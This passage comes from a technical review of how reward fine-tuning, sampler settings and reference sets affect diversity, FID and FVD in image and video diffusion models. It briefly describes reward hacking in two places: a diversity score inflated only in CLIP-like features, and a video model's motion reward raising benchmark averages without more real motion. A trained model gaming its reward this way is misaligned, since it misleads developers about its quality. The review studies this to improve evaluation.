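| DiverseGRPO | 0.855 | 0.513 | 0.158 | 0.34 | 55.6 | 20.9 |
| DRIFT | 0.939 | 0.627 | 0.195 | 0.34 | 56.5 | 22.1 |

The same test used 200 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which narrowed more:

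| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Reward | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.288 | 0.649 | 0.214 | 1.00 | 81.2 | 0 |
| CADS (no training) | 0.274 | 0.691 | 0.231 | 0.60 | 84.8 | 5.8 |
| GRPO | 0.803 | 0.361 | 0.102 | 0.08 | 36.8 | 47.3 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.811 | 0.394 | 0.112 | 0.12 | 40.2 | 42.4 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.790 | 0.447 | 0.122 | 0.15 | 49.7 | 31.5 |
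| GARDO | 0.844 | 0.449 | 0.115 | 0.11 | 46.8 | 37.6 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.865 | 0.433 | 0.115 | 0.09 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| DRIFT | 0.935 | 0.459 | 0.134 | 0.18 | 50.2 | 36.3 |

Every trained model, including DRIFT, is much less varied than its starting checkpoint, and the same is true in the HPSv2 runs. But a model with a recall of 0.08 may still be able to draw the other 92%. *ReNFT* (2026) describes this kind of collapse as a compression of probability, in which the suppressed kinds of image may still be reachable, and proposes to repair it from inside the model.

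### FID against the starting checkpoint

The starting checkpoint scores exactly 0 on FID and 1 on recall because the evaluation compares its images with themselves. A fresh set of images from the same checkpoint would score slightly worse on both just from random sampling, but the tables don't show how much worse.

The choice of reference also means that training cannot improve this FID. Any change in the output distribution that shows up in the features makes it worse, even a desirable one. In the four-answer example, a model that only stopped giving the worthless answer would score worse. The FID was therefore certain to worsen as the reward improved, and only the size of the change is informative.

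The size of the FID reflects both how far a model's images have moved from the originals and how much variety they have lost. CADS produces more varied images than the starting checkpoint by DreamSim, CLIP and the Vendi score, but its FID is still 8.3. Among the trained models, GRPO with a KL penalty and DRIFT have nearly the same recall and Vendi score on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DRIFT has much more DreamSim diversity but a worse FID, 22.1 against 18.1. It also has a far better reward, so it probably moved its images further from the originals without reducing their variety more than GRPO did. The KL penalty directly discourages such movement, which gives GRPO an advantage on this FID.

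Liu, Li and colleagues report that DRIFT's FID is on average 5% to 9% better than that of the five other trained methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 2% to 4% worse than that of the six others on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DRIFT's FID is better than plain GRPO's on both base models and with both rewards. The mixed result arises because some of the competing methods stayed closer to the starting checkpoint, so it doesn't show that preserving variety harms FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

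Models with less diverse outputs tended to have a worse FID. Among the trained models, the rank correlation between Vendi score and FID ranged from −0.46 to −0.89 across the four combinations of base model and reward. Each combination had only six or seven models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Liu, Huang and colleagues also measure FID against the starting checkpoint's images, and list it under "Diversity". On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with PickScore, their method improved FID by 23% over plain GRPO at a similar reward, from 56.2 to 43.1, and improved DreamSim diversity by 19%. In the DRIFT tables, the relative improvement in FID between the same two methods is almost the same, though the prompts and absolute scores differ.

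Papers label FID differently. *ImageReFL* (2025) also counts it as a diversity metric. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) calls it a measure of "prior preservation" and reports diversity separately, while *VARD* (2025) calculates it prompt by prompt and interprets it as deviation from the pretrained model. The CADS rows support reading FID as a measure of deviation, which can also occur when a model becomes more varied.

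### FID against real images

If the reference set consists of real images, the starting checkpoint no longer scores 0, so reward training could improve FID. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AR-GRPO* using LlamaGen, a model that builds an image from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. They trained three sizes of the model on a reward that combined prompt match, image quality and realism, with a KL penalty of strength 0.1. The reference set was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

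| LlamaGen model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, 256 pixels | 5.46 → 5.91 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.46 → 0.40 |
| B, 384 pixels | 6.44 → 7.64 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.46 → 0.34 |
| L, 384 pixels | 3.08 → 4.24 | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.52 → 0.44 |
| XL, 384 pixels | 2.78 → 3.63 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.54 → 0.48 |

In all four cases precision improved, and recall and FID worsened. An 8% worsening of FID, as in the first row, could be random variation between checkpoints. The other three are between 19% and 38%, and the agreement of recall across all four models makes chance an unlikely explanation. Yuan and colleagues call the FID scores "comparable" before and after, which is generous for the larger models. (FID also depends on the sampler and the choice of photographs, but neither explains why precision and recall should separate so consistently.)

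The Inception Score, an older population metric, improved in all four cases. It is higher when a classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many classes. Here the evaluator chooses the classes, so the score can't worsen much when the model draws every dog in the same pose. A population metric can therefore improve along with the reward while the model's images become less varied.

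In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case. They trained SiT, a diffusion-type model of ImageNet, on ImageReward until the reward stopped improving. FID worsened from 8.3 to 34.3. The sample images look alike, and many have odd rainbow patterns. Because the comparison has no separate score for variety, we can't tell how much of the 26-point increase comes from the rainbow patterns and how much from the loss of variety. Training on FID itself improved FID to 5.8, but that approach has its own problems.

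### Reward training without the narrowing

Loss of variety is not inevitable. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX, another open image model, on PickScore. They used Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for models that turn noise into an image along a learned flow, and added terms that keep the images spread out in the features of an image network. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and calculated Vendi scores with features from CLIP and from DINO, a network trained on unlabeled images.

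| FLUX model | PickScore | ImageReward | Vendi (DINO) | Vendi (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.226 | 1.089 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Spread kept in DINO features | 0.237 | 1.328 | 6.88 | 3.94 |
| Spread kept in PickScore features | 0.240 | 1.335 | 5.44 | 7.33 |

The last two models beat the starting checkpoint on both rewards and both Vendi scores. The final row is somewhat suspect because its Vendi score almost triples with CLIP features but hardly changes with DINO features, and PickScore is itself a fine-tuned CLIP. Training may have increased a kind of variation that strongly affects the features of CLIP-like networks but not those of other networks, which would be reward hacking of a diversity score. The model trained with DINO features is more convincing, since its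 Vendi score also improved substantially with CLIP features. Over-dispersion can't be ruled out because there is no target distribution to compare with. But the original FLUX is quite narrow by this measure compared with SDXL, an older model that has a DINO Vendi score of 8.50 on the same prompts.

Tan and colleagues also show why policy entropy, a warning sign that language model developers often monitor, doesn't work for these models. Policy entropy measures the randomness of the model's choice at each step. In Flow-GRPO, each step adds Gaussian noise whose variance follows a preset schedule. The entropy of Gaussian noise depends only on its variance, and training changes only the mean, so policy entropy stays constant even if every trajectory ends at nearly the same picture. LlamaGen instead samples tokens from a learned distribution, so its entropy can change, and Yuan and colleagues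 saw it fall as recall worsened.

Two smaller results agree with those from the FLUX models. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) uses a reward that compares whole sets of generated images with real ones, and its best version improved FID, precision and recall on ImageNet. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with LOOP, a variant that draws several images per prompt for each update. On four animal prompts, drawing more images improved both the reward and the variety. The paper compares trained models with each other, so it doesn't show whether LOOP kept all the variety of its starting checkpoint.

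### A microscopy model that narrowed without a reward

Reward isn't necessary for the narrowing either. In *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy*, Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on images of microtubules, thin filaments that give cells their structure. The model takes a mask marking where the filaments lie and generates a realistic image. They used ordinary diffusion training throughout, so the comparison is between earlier and later checkpoints of a run, not before and after fine-tuning.

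The realism score is the average similarity of each generated image to its ten nearest real images, which makes it a per-sample metric. The diversity score is the average similarity between generated images, so higher values mean less variety. Real images score 0.88. Both scores use features from DINOv2, a successor to DINO.

In the middle of training, between epochs 150 and 400, the two similarities had a correlation of only 0.09 across checkpoints. After epoch 400 it was 0.58, so the checkpoints whose images looked most like real ones also tended to produce images that looked most like each other. Treating the 31 checkpoints in this late phase as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.78, but checkpoints from the same run aren't really independent. Similarity to real images also rose as colour distance from them fell (correlation −0.71), which Koddenbrock and colleagues attribute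 to the model settling on a fixed palette.

In the main run, the realism score levelled off at about 0.97 from epoch 100. One appendix describes the Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features as improving late in training, and another describes it as flat and noisy. It is therefore somewhat too simple to say that realism keeps improving while diversity collapses. The clearest evidence for that pattern comes from two checkpoints. The last one had a better Fréchet distance than the one from epoch 315 (0.07 against 0.14), but its images were less varied (their similarity to each other was 0.93 against 0.89).

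Koddenbrock and colleagues argue that realism and diversity scores each have a degenerate optimum. A model could maximise realism by repeating one very typical image, and diversity by producing incoherent noise. A Fréchet distance is optimal when the spread of the generated images matches that of the real data, so their claim that it also favours collapse when used alone is too strong. It can still favour a narrower checkpoint over a wider one when neither is near that optimum.

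They therefore choose a checkpoint by the geometric mean of realism, diversity and colour accuracy, so that good scores on two can't make up for a very poor score on the third. The diversity score measures the gap from the real images' diversity, so noise doesn't score higher for being more varied than the data. In the main run, the selected checkpoint was epoch 90 using realism alone, epoch 250 using diversity alone, and epoch 315 using both.

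The choice of checkpoint affected how well a segmentation network, which traces filaments in images, worked on real images after training on generated ones. Its median score was 0.67 with images from epoch 315 and 0.52 with images from the last epoch, and epoch 315 gave the higher score in all four splits of the data. Training on real images gave 0.66. Experts failed to tell epoch 315's images from real ones, with 56 correct answers in 110 trials, but they judged one generated image at a time, so the test couldn't have detected a collapse.

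An epoch's rank depends on how the metric is calculated. After a reviewer noticed training images in the reference set, a corrected calculation ranked epoch 350 first and epoch 315 second. With other feature networks, epoch 315 ranked as low as 112th of 200. Conventional overfitting doesn't seem to explain the narrowing, because the losses on training and validation images worsened together, with no widening gap between them.

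### Which metrics accompanied the narrowing

Wherever researchers measured variety before and after training on a per-sample reward with no term for diversity, the reward improved and variety fell. FID also worsened wherever they calculated it, against either kind of reference. But a worse FID is the least dependable part of this pattern, because CADS had a worse FID without any loss of variety, and the late microscopy checkpoint had a better FID even though it had lost variety.

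Recall against the starting checkpoint has a similar weakness, since CADS scored only 0.65 even though it produced more varied images. Only the scores calculated from a model's outputs alone distinguished CADS from the collapsed models, when compared with the same scores for the starting checkpoint. The FLUX results suggest calculating these scores with at least two feature networks, including one unrelated to the training signal.

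## When does FID worsen although the model has not collapsed?

Adjusting the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a picture, can change a diffusion model's images without changing its weights. CADS did this in the DRIFT experiments, where the reference set was the model's own images. With real photographs as the reference set, two ordinary sampler settings can improve ImageReward while worsening FID. These experiments involve no training, so training can't be the cause of the worse FID.

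### Denoising steps and guidance

One setting is the number of denoising steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and the sampler removes part of it. These steps are short straight moves that approximate the smooth curve an exact calculation would follow from pure noise to a finished image. More steps reduce the numerical error in each image.

The other setting is the scale of classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) as a way to trade variety for quality. The network estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt ($\hat\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\hat\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the sampler uses

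$$\hat\epsilon=\hat\epsilon_\varnothing+\omega\,(\hat\epsilon_c-\hat\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

At $\omega=1$ this is just the estimate with the prompt. A larger $\omega$ exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes.

*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (Lee, Pak and colleagues, 2025), a paper about faster sampling, tested seven guidance scales on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each test used 50 sampling steps and 30,000 COCO captions, with the matching photographs as the reference set. The results table includes the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, and CMMD, a population metric that combines CLIP features with a kernel distance like KID's.

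| Guidance scale | FID | CMMD | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.44 | 0.567 | 25.15 | −0.286 |
| 3.5 | 9.14 | 0.542 | 25.69 | −0.092 |
| 4.5 | 10.64 | 0.548 | 25.94 | 0.007 |
| 5.5 | 12.03 | 0.562 | 26.11 | 0.072 |
| 6.5 | 13.22 | 0.577 | 26.23 | 0.116 |
| 7.5 | 14.13 | 0.589 | 26.30 | 0.148 |
| 8.5 | 14.90 | 0.603 | 26.37 | 0.174 |

FID is best at a scale of 2.5, the lowest tested, and CMMD is best at 3.5, while ImageReward keeps improving up to 8.5. Sample images at 2.5 had poor details or matched their prompts badly, so a developer who tuned the scale for FID would get visibly worse pictures.

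More denoising steps had a smaller effect. At a scale of 7.5, going from 20 steps to 35 and then to 50 improved ImageReward from 0.101 to 0.127 and then to 0.148. FID barely changed at first (13.37 to 13.34) and then worsened to 14.13, while CMMD worsened both times. Random error probably doesn't explain the 6% change in FID, since the two FIDs that Lee and colleagues report for the 50-step setting differ by only 0.08. But the CLIP score also worsened slightly, from 26.37 to 26.30, so not every per-sample metric improved with more steps.

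Some newer models show the same pattern. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) compares eight image models against ImageNet photographs, with PickScore on a scale of 0 to 100. With 25 steps, raising MeanFlow's guidance scale from 1 to 7 improved its PickScore from 19.8 to 20.5 but worsened its FID from 7.7 to 25.1. SoFlow is built to generate an image in one step. Giving it 25 steps improved its PickScore from 20.0 to 20.7 but worsened its FID from 4.0 to 11.6.

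The metrics tend to agree when a setting is plainly bad. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large needs far more than one step, and increasing the number to 25 improved its FID from 186 to 20 and its PickScore from 18.6 to 22.0. Lowering that model's guidance scale from 7 to 3.5 also improved both metrics. The benchmark's conclusion that the guidance scale with the best FID lowers PickScore is therefore too broad. It fails even for MeanFlow with a single step, where both metrics are better at scale 1 than at scale 7.

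Raising the guidance scale from 3.5 to 7.5 worsened Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID by 55%, more than AR-GRPO's reward training worsened it for any LlamaGen model. A comparison of models before and after fine-tuning should therefore use the same sampler settings. Even then, the same guidance scale may have a stronger effect after fine-tuning if training has widened the gap between the model's estimates with and without the prompt.

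### Guidance does reduce variety

Unchanged weights rule out training as the cause, but a sampler can reduce variety by itself. Let $p(x|c)$ be the model's distribution of images for a prompt $c$, and $p(x)$ its distribution without a prompt. An ideal sampler with guidance scale $\omega$ would draw from

$$p_\omega(x)\propto p(x|c)\left(\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}\right)^{\omega-1}.$$

This is the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty, where $p(x|c)$ is the starting checkpoint, $\log\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}$ is the reward and the penalty weight is $\beta=1/(\omega-1)$. A guidance scale of 7.5 gives a β of about 0.15. So stronger guidance should reduce the variety of images for much the same reason that reward training does.

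*Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other distribution gets the same average reward with a smaller KL divergence from $p(x|c)$, and shows that each further gain in reward adds more divergence than the last. Real samplers fall short of this ideal. When Metzer and colleagues raised the guidance scale on FLUX.2, a recent open model, the images for each prompt became more alike, but faster for some prompts than for others. At a scale of 6.25, the corgis in space all had the same pose, on a bicycle in front of a galaxy, while pictures of houses still showed different buildings at 13.

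Other measurements also link guidance to lower diversity. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses an older form of guidance based on a separate image classifier. On ImageNet, increasing its scale from 0 to 4 raised precision from 0.70 to 0.86 but lowered recall from 0.65 to 0.37. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) reports that, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and COCO, scales above 2 improve precision but worsen FID and recall. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (Li, Liu and Kawaguchi, 2026) measured the gap between the model's estimates with and without the prompt at the start of sampling. Across 1,000 prompts, the Vendi score of ten images tended to be lower where the gap was larger (rank correlation −0.4).

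Guidance also moves the images, however. Metzer and colleagues measure the total loss of coverage as the KL divergence of the guided distribution from $p(x)$, and split it as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\omega\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{-H(p_\omega)}_{\text{narrowing}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\omega}[-\log p(x)]}_{\text{moving}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The first term grows when the guided images become less varied, and the second when they move to places where the model seldom goes without a prompt. Lee and colleagues didn't measure variety, so their results don't show how much of the 6.5-point worsening in FID between scales 2.5 and 8.5 comes from each.

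The theorem of Metzer and colleagues concerns distance from the model's own distribution, not from real photographs. In the classifier experiment, FID was best at a guidance scale of 0.5, not 0, although recall had already fallen to 0.59. A little guidance can correct some of the model's errors and bring its images closer to real ones, despite the lost variety.

High guidance does reduce the variety of the outputs, but the model has not collapsed, because lowering the guidance scale restores that variety. The number of denoising steps is a cleaner test, since changing it isn't meant to change the distribution.

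### The same change with six reference sets

In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) repeated the step experiment with six reference sets. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a guidance scale of 7.5 and eight step counts from 15 to 50. For each reference set, they generated one image per real image, using the set's own captions or class names as prompts and the same starting noise at every step count.

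ImageReward generally improved with more steps. FID improved on the two sets of faces, worsened on three sets of varied photographs, and hardly changed on MJHQ-30K, a set of Midjourney images.

| Reference set | Density | Effective rank | FID with more steps | R² of FID with precision | R² of FID with recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | −2.36 | 1220 | improves | 0.95 | 0.00 |
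| FFHQ (faces) | −2.48 | 1243 | improves | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| COCO | −2.67 | 1337 | worsens | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | −2.68 | 1431 | worsens | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| MJHQ-30K | −2.74 | 1341 | nearly flat | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Flickr30K | −2.80 | 1341 | worsens | 0.31 | 0.85 |

Density here is the average of $-\log d$, where $d$ is the distance from a real image's features to those of its 80th nearest neighbour. A higher density means a more tightly packed set. Effective rank estimates how many directions in feature space the set spreads over. Like the Vendi score, it is the exponential of an entropy, here the entropy of the feature matrix's singular values.

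Lee and Pak fitted a line to FID against the number of steps for each set. The six slopes were not all equal (p < 0.001). Density explained 71% of the variation in slope and effective rank 66%, and FID improved more readily on dense sets of low rank. The figures were 76% and 60% with KID in place of FID, and 83% and 84% with DINOv2 features in place of Inception's. So neither the Fréchet formula nor the Inception network can fully explain the reversal.

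Each slope comes from eight measurements, so the data are enough to show that the slopes differ across the six datasets. The evidence for why they differ is weak, because any explanation has only six slopes to fit. The table lists the sets from densest to sparsest, but FID stops following that order below the two face sets: COCO is denser than MJHQ-30K, yet FID worsened on COCO and stayed flat on MJHQ-30K. Effective rank hardly differs between those two sets, so it doesn't explain the difference well either. The result is mostly a contrast between face sets and the rest, which differ in many ways. Density and effective rank also have a correlation of −0.79 across the six sets, so they aren't two independent explanations. Lee and Pak note that they tested only one generator, which may fit some kinds of image better than others.

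Their mathematical model doesn't produce the reversal. It assumes that the generated features are real features plus noise of variance $\lambda^2$ in every direction. If the real data occupy $r$ of $D$ directions, the Fréchet distance is approximately $(D-r)\lambda^2$. Reducing the noise therefore always lowers the distance, and $r$ only affects by how much.

FID follows recall more closely than precision on COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K, and precision more closely on the other three datasets. Lee and Pak conclude that FID depends more on coverage when the reference set is diverse. The fits are only suggestive, because each R² comes from eight points in one sweep, and any two quantities that change steadily with the number of steps will be correlated.

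They recommend using concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ. FID would then agree with ImageReward more often, but FID measured against faces is of little use for judging a model's street scenes, and a population metric that always agrees with the per-sample metric adds little information.

### Splitting FID by direction

Lee and Kim look for the cause inside FID itself, by dividing it among directions in feature space. (They apply the same method to video.) Like FID, their method treats the real and generated features as two Gaussian clouds. Imagine moving every point of the real cloud so that the result matches the generated cloud, at the smallest possible average squared distance. The best way to do this sends a point $x$ to

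$$T(x)=\mu_g+A(x-\mu_r),\qquad A=\Sigma_r^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_r^{-1/2}.$$

The average squared distance that the points travel is exactly the Fréchet distance. For a direction $w$ of length 1, Lee and Kim count only the travel along $w$:

$$\text{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big]=\big(w^\top(\mu_r-\mu_g)\big)^2+w^\top(I-A)\,\Sigma_r\,(I-A)\,w.$$

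The first term comes from the difference between the means and the second from the difference between the covariances. The values of $\text{FD}(w)$ over a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the total.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the real data. The generated images are shifted by 0.5 along one feature and have half the standard deviation along the other. The total distance is 0.5, of which the shifted feature contributes 0.25 through the mean term and the narrowed feature contributes 0.25 through the covariance term. Reporting the two terms separately therefore distinguishes the shift from the collapse.

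The covariance term can be positive even when the spread along a direction is unchanged. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 in both sets of images, but have a correlation of 0.6 in the generated images and none in the real ones, the distance is 0.21. Each feature contributes about 0.10 to it, even though each feature on its own has the same distribution in both sets. Lee and Kim therefore also report the means and variances along each direction.

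To find the directions that contribute most, they compute the matrix $M=\mathbb{E}[(x-T(x))(x-T(x))^\top]$. Since $\text{FD}(w)=w^\top Mw$, the top eigenvector of $M$ is the direction with the largest contribution. The next eigenvector has the largest contribution among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

An eigenvector is only a list of 2,048 numbers, so they tried to name each one. They wrote 24 pairs of opposing descriptions, such as a single clean subject against a cluttered scene, and used CLIP to find the 10% of real photographs that best matched each description. For each pair, the difference between the two groups' average Inception features gave a concept direction. They then fitted each eigenvector with a combination of as few concept directions as possible and named it after the concepts with the largest weights.

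### A drift toward simpler compositions

With 50 steps and COCO as the reference, the top direction accounted for 24.0% of FID and the next for 3.8%. The main concept in the fit was simple composition, with a weight of 0.55, followed by depth of field, with 0.12. Along this direction, the generated images were on average 0.69 standard deviations closer to the single-subject end than the COCO photographs.

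Lee and Kim then kept the 50-step directions fixed and tracked their contributions across the eight step counts. The top direction accounted for about two thirds of the increase in FID (a slope of 0.66, with an R² of 0.96), while the second and third accounted for 3% and 2%. Between 15 and 50 steps, the gap between the generated and real means along the top direction grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. The mean term depends on the square of this gap, so it grew by roughly 40%, assuming the spread along this direction hardly changed.

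The evidence for a shift is stronger than the evidence for the concepts used to describe it. The top direction is almost the same as the line between the two means (their cosine similarity is 0.99), and the mean term makes up 85% of its contribution. The named concepts, however, reproduce this direction only with a similarity of 0.74. When Lee and Kim measured the simple-composition direction on its own, it accounted for 10.9% of FID and about two fifths of the increase. The rest of the two thirds is still mostly a shift, but is harder to describe.

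With DINOv2 features, the top direction was again most closely related to simple composition and accounted for 14.0% of the distance. This check covered only the 50-step images, so it doesn't confirm what drives the increase.

The decomposition also explains the results on the six reference sets better than density does. Between 15 and 50 steps, the average generated image moved in a similar direction in all six comparisons, even though the captions differed (cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.88). This took the images further from the reference on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, but closer to it on the face sets.

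The same drift in the generated images can increase or decrease the squared gap between their mean and the reference mean, depending on where the reference mean lies. Suppose the generated mean rises by 0.11 standard deviations. If it started 0.58 above the reference mean, the squared gap grows from 0.34 to 0.48. If it started 0.58 below, the squared gap shrinks from 0.34 to 0.22.

The MJHQ-30K results also fit this account. The images again drifted away from the reference along the top direction, but small improvements along many other directions cancelled the effect. A reference set of dense, cluttered scenes, such as market stalls, would help to separate the two explanations. With more steps, FID on this set should improve if density is the cause and worsen if drift is.

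### Do more steps also narrow the images?

The top direction accounts for two thirds of the increase in FID, so some real narrowing is still possible. Lee and Kim ranked the directions by their contribution to FID and added up their shares of the increase. The sum reached 162% of the net increase after about 440 directions, and the remaining roughly 1,600 lowered it to 100%. In those remaining directions, the variance of the generated images shrank by about 1.5% between 15 and 50 steps.

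That shrinkage is a loss of spread, but it improved FID, so it can't be why FID worsened. It probably brought the spread closer to that of the real photographs, since otherwise it should have raised FID. Numerical error may have added a little false variety to the images generated in few steps.

Stable Diffusion 1.5's images vary less than COCO's along the second direction, which relates to brightness, weather and indoor scenes. But this direction accounts for only 3% of the increase in FID, so most of this lack of variety was already present at 15 steps.

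Neither study can exclude a loss of variety within each prompt, because both generated only one image per caption. The variance of the whole set combines variance between prompts and variance within them. If variance within prompts made up 30% of the total, for example, a 1.5% fall in the total could reflect a 5% fall within prompts. A large collapse is unlikely, though, because the sampler in these experiments, DDIM, adds no noise during sampling. With the same starting noise, a 50-step image is therefore a more exact version of the 15-step image rather than a new sample.

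### Telling a shift from lost spread and lower quality

A worse FID can come from a shift in content, a loss of spread or lower quality. Each leaves different traces in other measurements.

| Change in the images | Mean along the main directions | Variety among images of one prompt | Scores of single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in content | moves away from the reference | stays about the same | same or better |
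| Loss of spread | may not move | falls | same or better |
| Lower quality | often moves | can rise or fall | worse |

The directional decomposition is best at detecting a shift, because it shows how much of the increase in FID comes from the mean term. Repeating the FID calculation with a second reference set takes less work. If the drift worsens FID against COCO but improves it against portraits, a general loss of quality does not easily explain it.

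The most direct evidence of a loss of spread is again a diversity score for several images generated from one prompt, and recall is again a poor substitute. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) compares images from several guidance scales with a reference set generated at a scale of 5. Recall was highest at 5 and fell on both sides, including at lower scales, where the images were more varied. Even for two sets generated at the same scale, the common nearest-neighbour method gave precision and recall of about 0.66 and 0.67 instead of 1. Recall is also an unstable way to rank checkpoints. According to *The FID Lottery* (2026), the ranking partway through training is almost useless for predicting the final one.

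Lower quality should show up in per-sample metrics, but a single metric isn't enough. ImageReward might give higher scores to simple compositions, so part of its improvement with more steps could reflect the same drift that worsened FID. Human ratings or a separate check for visible faults would help to test this.

These measurements could also show whether Openjourney, the model fine-tuned on Midjourney pictures, lost variety or only changed its style. A change of style would be the better explanation if most of the difference in FID came from the mean term and Openjourney's images for the same prompt varied as much as Stable Diffusion 1.4's.

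## How can a video model lose motion while its FVD improves?

More denoising steps worsened the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 even though the model hadn't changed. A video model's population metric can instead improve while the model gets clearly worse at something people want, such as motion. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's FVD, the Fréchet distance for video, while leaving many of its clips almost still.

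### Fine-tuning on real clips

Their first model was Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), an open model that turns a picture into a short clip. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 clips from DAVIS, a collection of real videos. Their second was Wan2.2, a larger model that also takes a text prompt. They fine-tuned it on videos of objects deforming.

They scored the clips with VBench, a benchmark that rates video on many dimensions. One of these, dynamic degree, is the share of clips in which estimated pixel movement between frames is large enough to count as motion. VBench's motion average combines dynamic degree with smoothness and freedom from flicker. The separate motion score measures how much a clip moves. These are all per-sample metrics because each clip gets its own score.

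| Model | FVD | VBench appearance | VBench motion | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, starting checkpoint | 396 | 83.7 | 85.9 | 4.39 |
| SVD, supervised fine-tuning | 323 | 85.1 | 76.1 | 2.69 |
| SVD, motion reward | 503 | 81.6 | 91.0 | 4.29 |
| Wan2.2, starting checkpoint | 285 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 2.96 |
| Wan2.2, supervised fine-tuning | 151 | 87.1 | 83.3 | 1.94 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved FVD and appearance on both models but worsened both measures of motion. SVD's dynamic degree fell from 0.67 to 0.33. That drop alone should lower the motion average, which also includes smoothness and flicker, by about 11 points. The average fell by only 9.8, so smoothness and flicker must have improved a little, as one would expect from clips that hardly move.

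Ye and colleagues calculated SVD's FVD on DAVIS validation clips, so part of the improvement probably means the model had learned what DAVIS videos look like. The VBench scores come from VBench's own test pictures, so the model could in principle have kept more of its motion on DAVIS scenes than on VBench's. Measuring dynamic degree on the DAVIS clips would settle this. But the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared on two models and again when SVD was fine-tuned with an extra loss for tracking points (FVD 317, motion score 2.84).

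### Training on a motion reward

The third row of the table shows the reverse disagreement. Here the reward came from a network that Ye and colleagues had trained to tell real clips from generated ones by a quantity called the transport residual,

$$\delta=\frac{\partial I}{\partial t}+\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I,$$

where $I$ is the brightness at a point and $\mathbf{u}$ is the estimated velocity of the pixels there. If every patch of an object keeps its brightness as it moves, $\delta$ is zero. Real videos have changing light and camera noise, so $\delta$ isn't exactly zero in them, and the network learns what the residuals of real motion look like. (Pushing $\delta$ itself toward zero produced blurry, static clips.)

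With this reward alone, alongside the usual loss on real clips, SVD got the best VBench motion average of any version in the study. But its appearance worsened and its FVD rose from 396 to 503, which Ye and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The motion score supports this interpretation, because at 4.29 it was slightly below the starting checkpoint's, so the clips didn't move more. The overall VBench score, a plain average of nine dimensions, still improved from 84.4 to 84.8. FVD was a better guide here than that average, which would have led a developer who relied on it to accept the model.

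Another experiment used a somewhat more stable version of the training and varied the weight of the reward relative to the loss on real clips. After nine epochs, FVD was 414 at the lowest weight, 493 at ten times that weight and 570 at a hundred times. The reward improved the most over the whole run at the highest weight, but both VBench averages got worse after epoch 5, which makes this a clearer case of reward hacking than the one in the table.

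None of this means that FVD detected anything wrong with the motion. The study covers eleven versions of SVD: the starting checkpoint, five from different training methods and five from tests of SHIFT's components. Across them, FVD improved almost in step with the VBench appearance average (correlation −0.99), but versions with better VBench motion averages tended to have worse FVD (correlation +0.90). Appearance and motion traded off against each other in these models, so the second correlation may be only a by-product of the first. Still, FVD adds little information beyond the appearance average for these eleven models.

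### Why appearance outweighs motion in FVD

A Fréchet distance adds up the gaps along all features, so a gain on one feature can outweigh a loss on another. Suppose one feature encodes appearance and another encodes motion. The starting checkpoint's mean is off by 1 on appearance and exactly right on motion, for a distance of 1. Fine-tuning halves the appearance gap to 0.5 and opens a motion gap of 0.6. The distance falls to $0.25+0.36=0.61$, even though motion got worse. This result depends on how strongly the feature network encodes each property. If it encoded motion twice as strongly, the motion gap would be 1.2 and the distance $0.25+1.44=1.69$, so the same fine-tuned model would look worse than its starting checkpoint.

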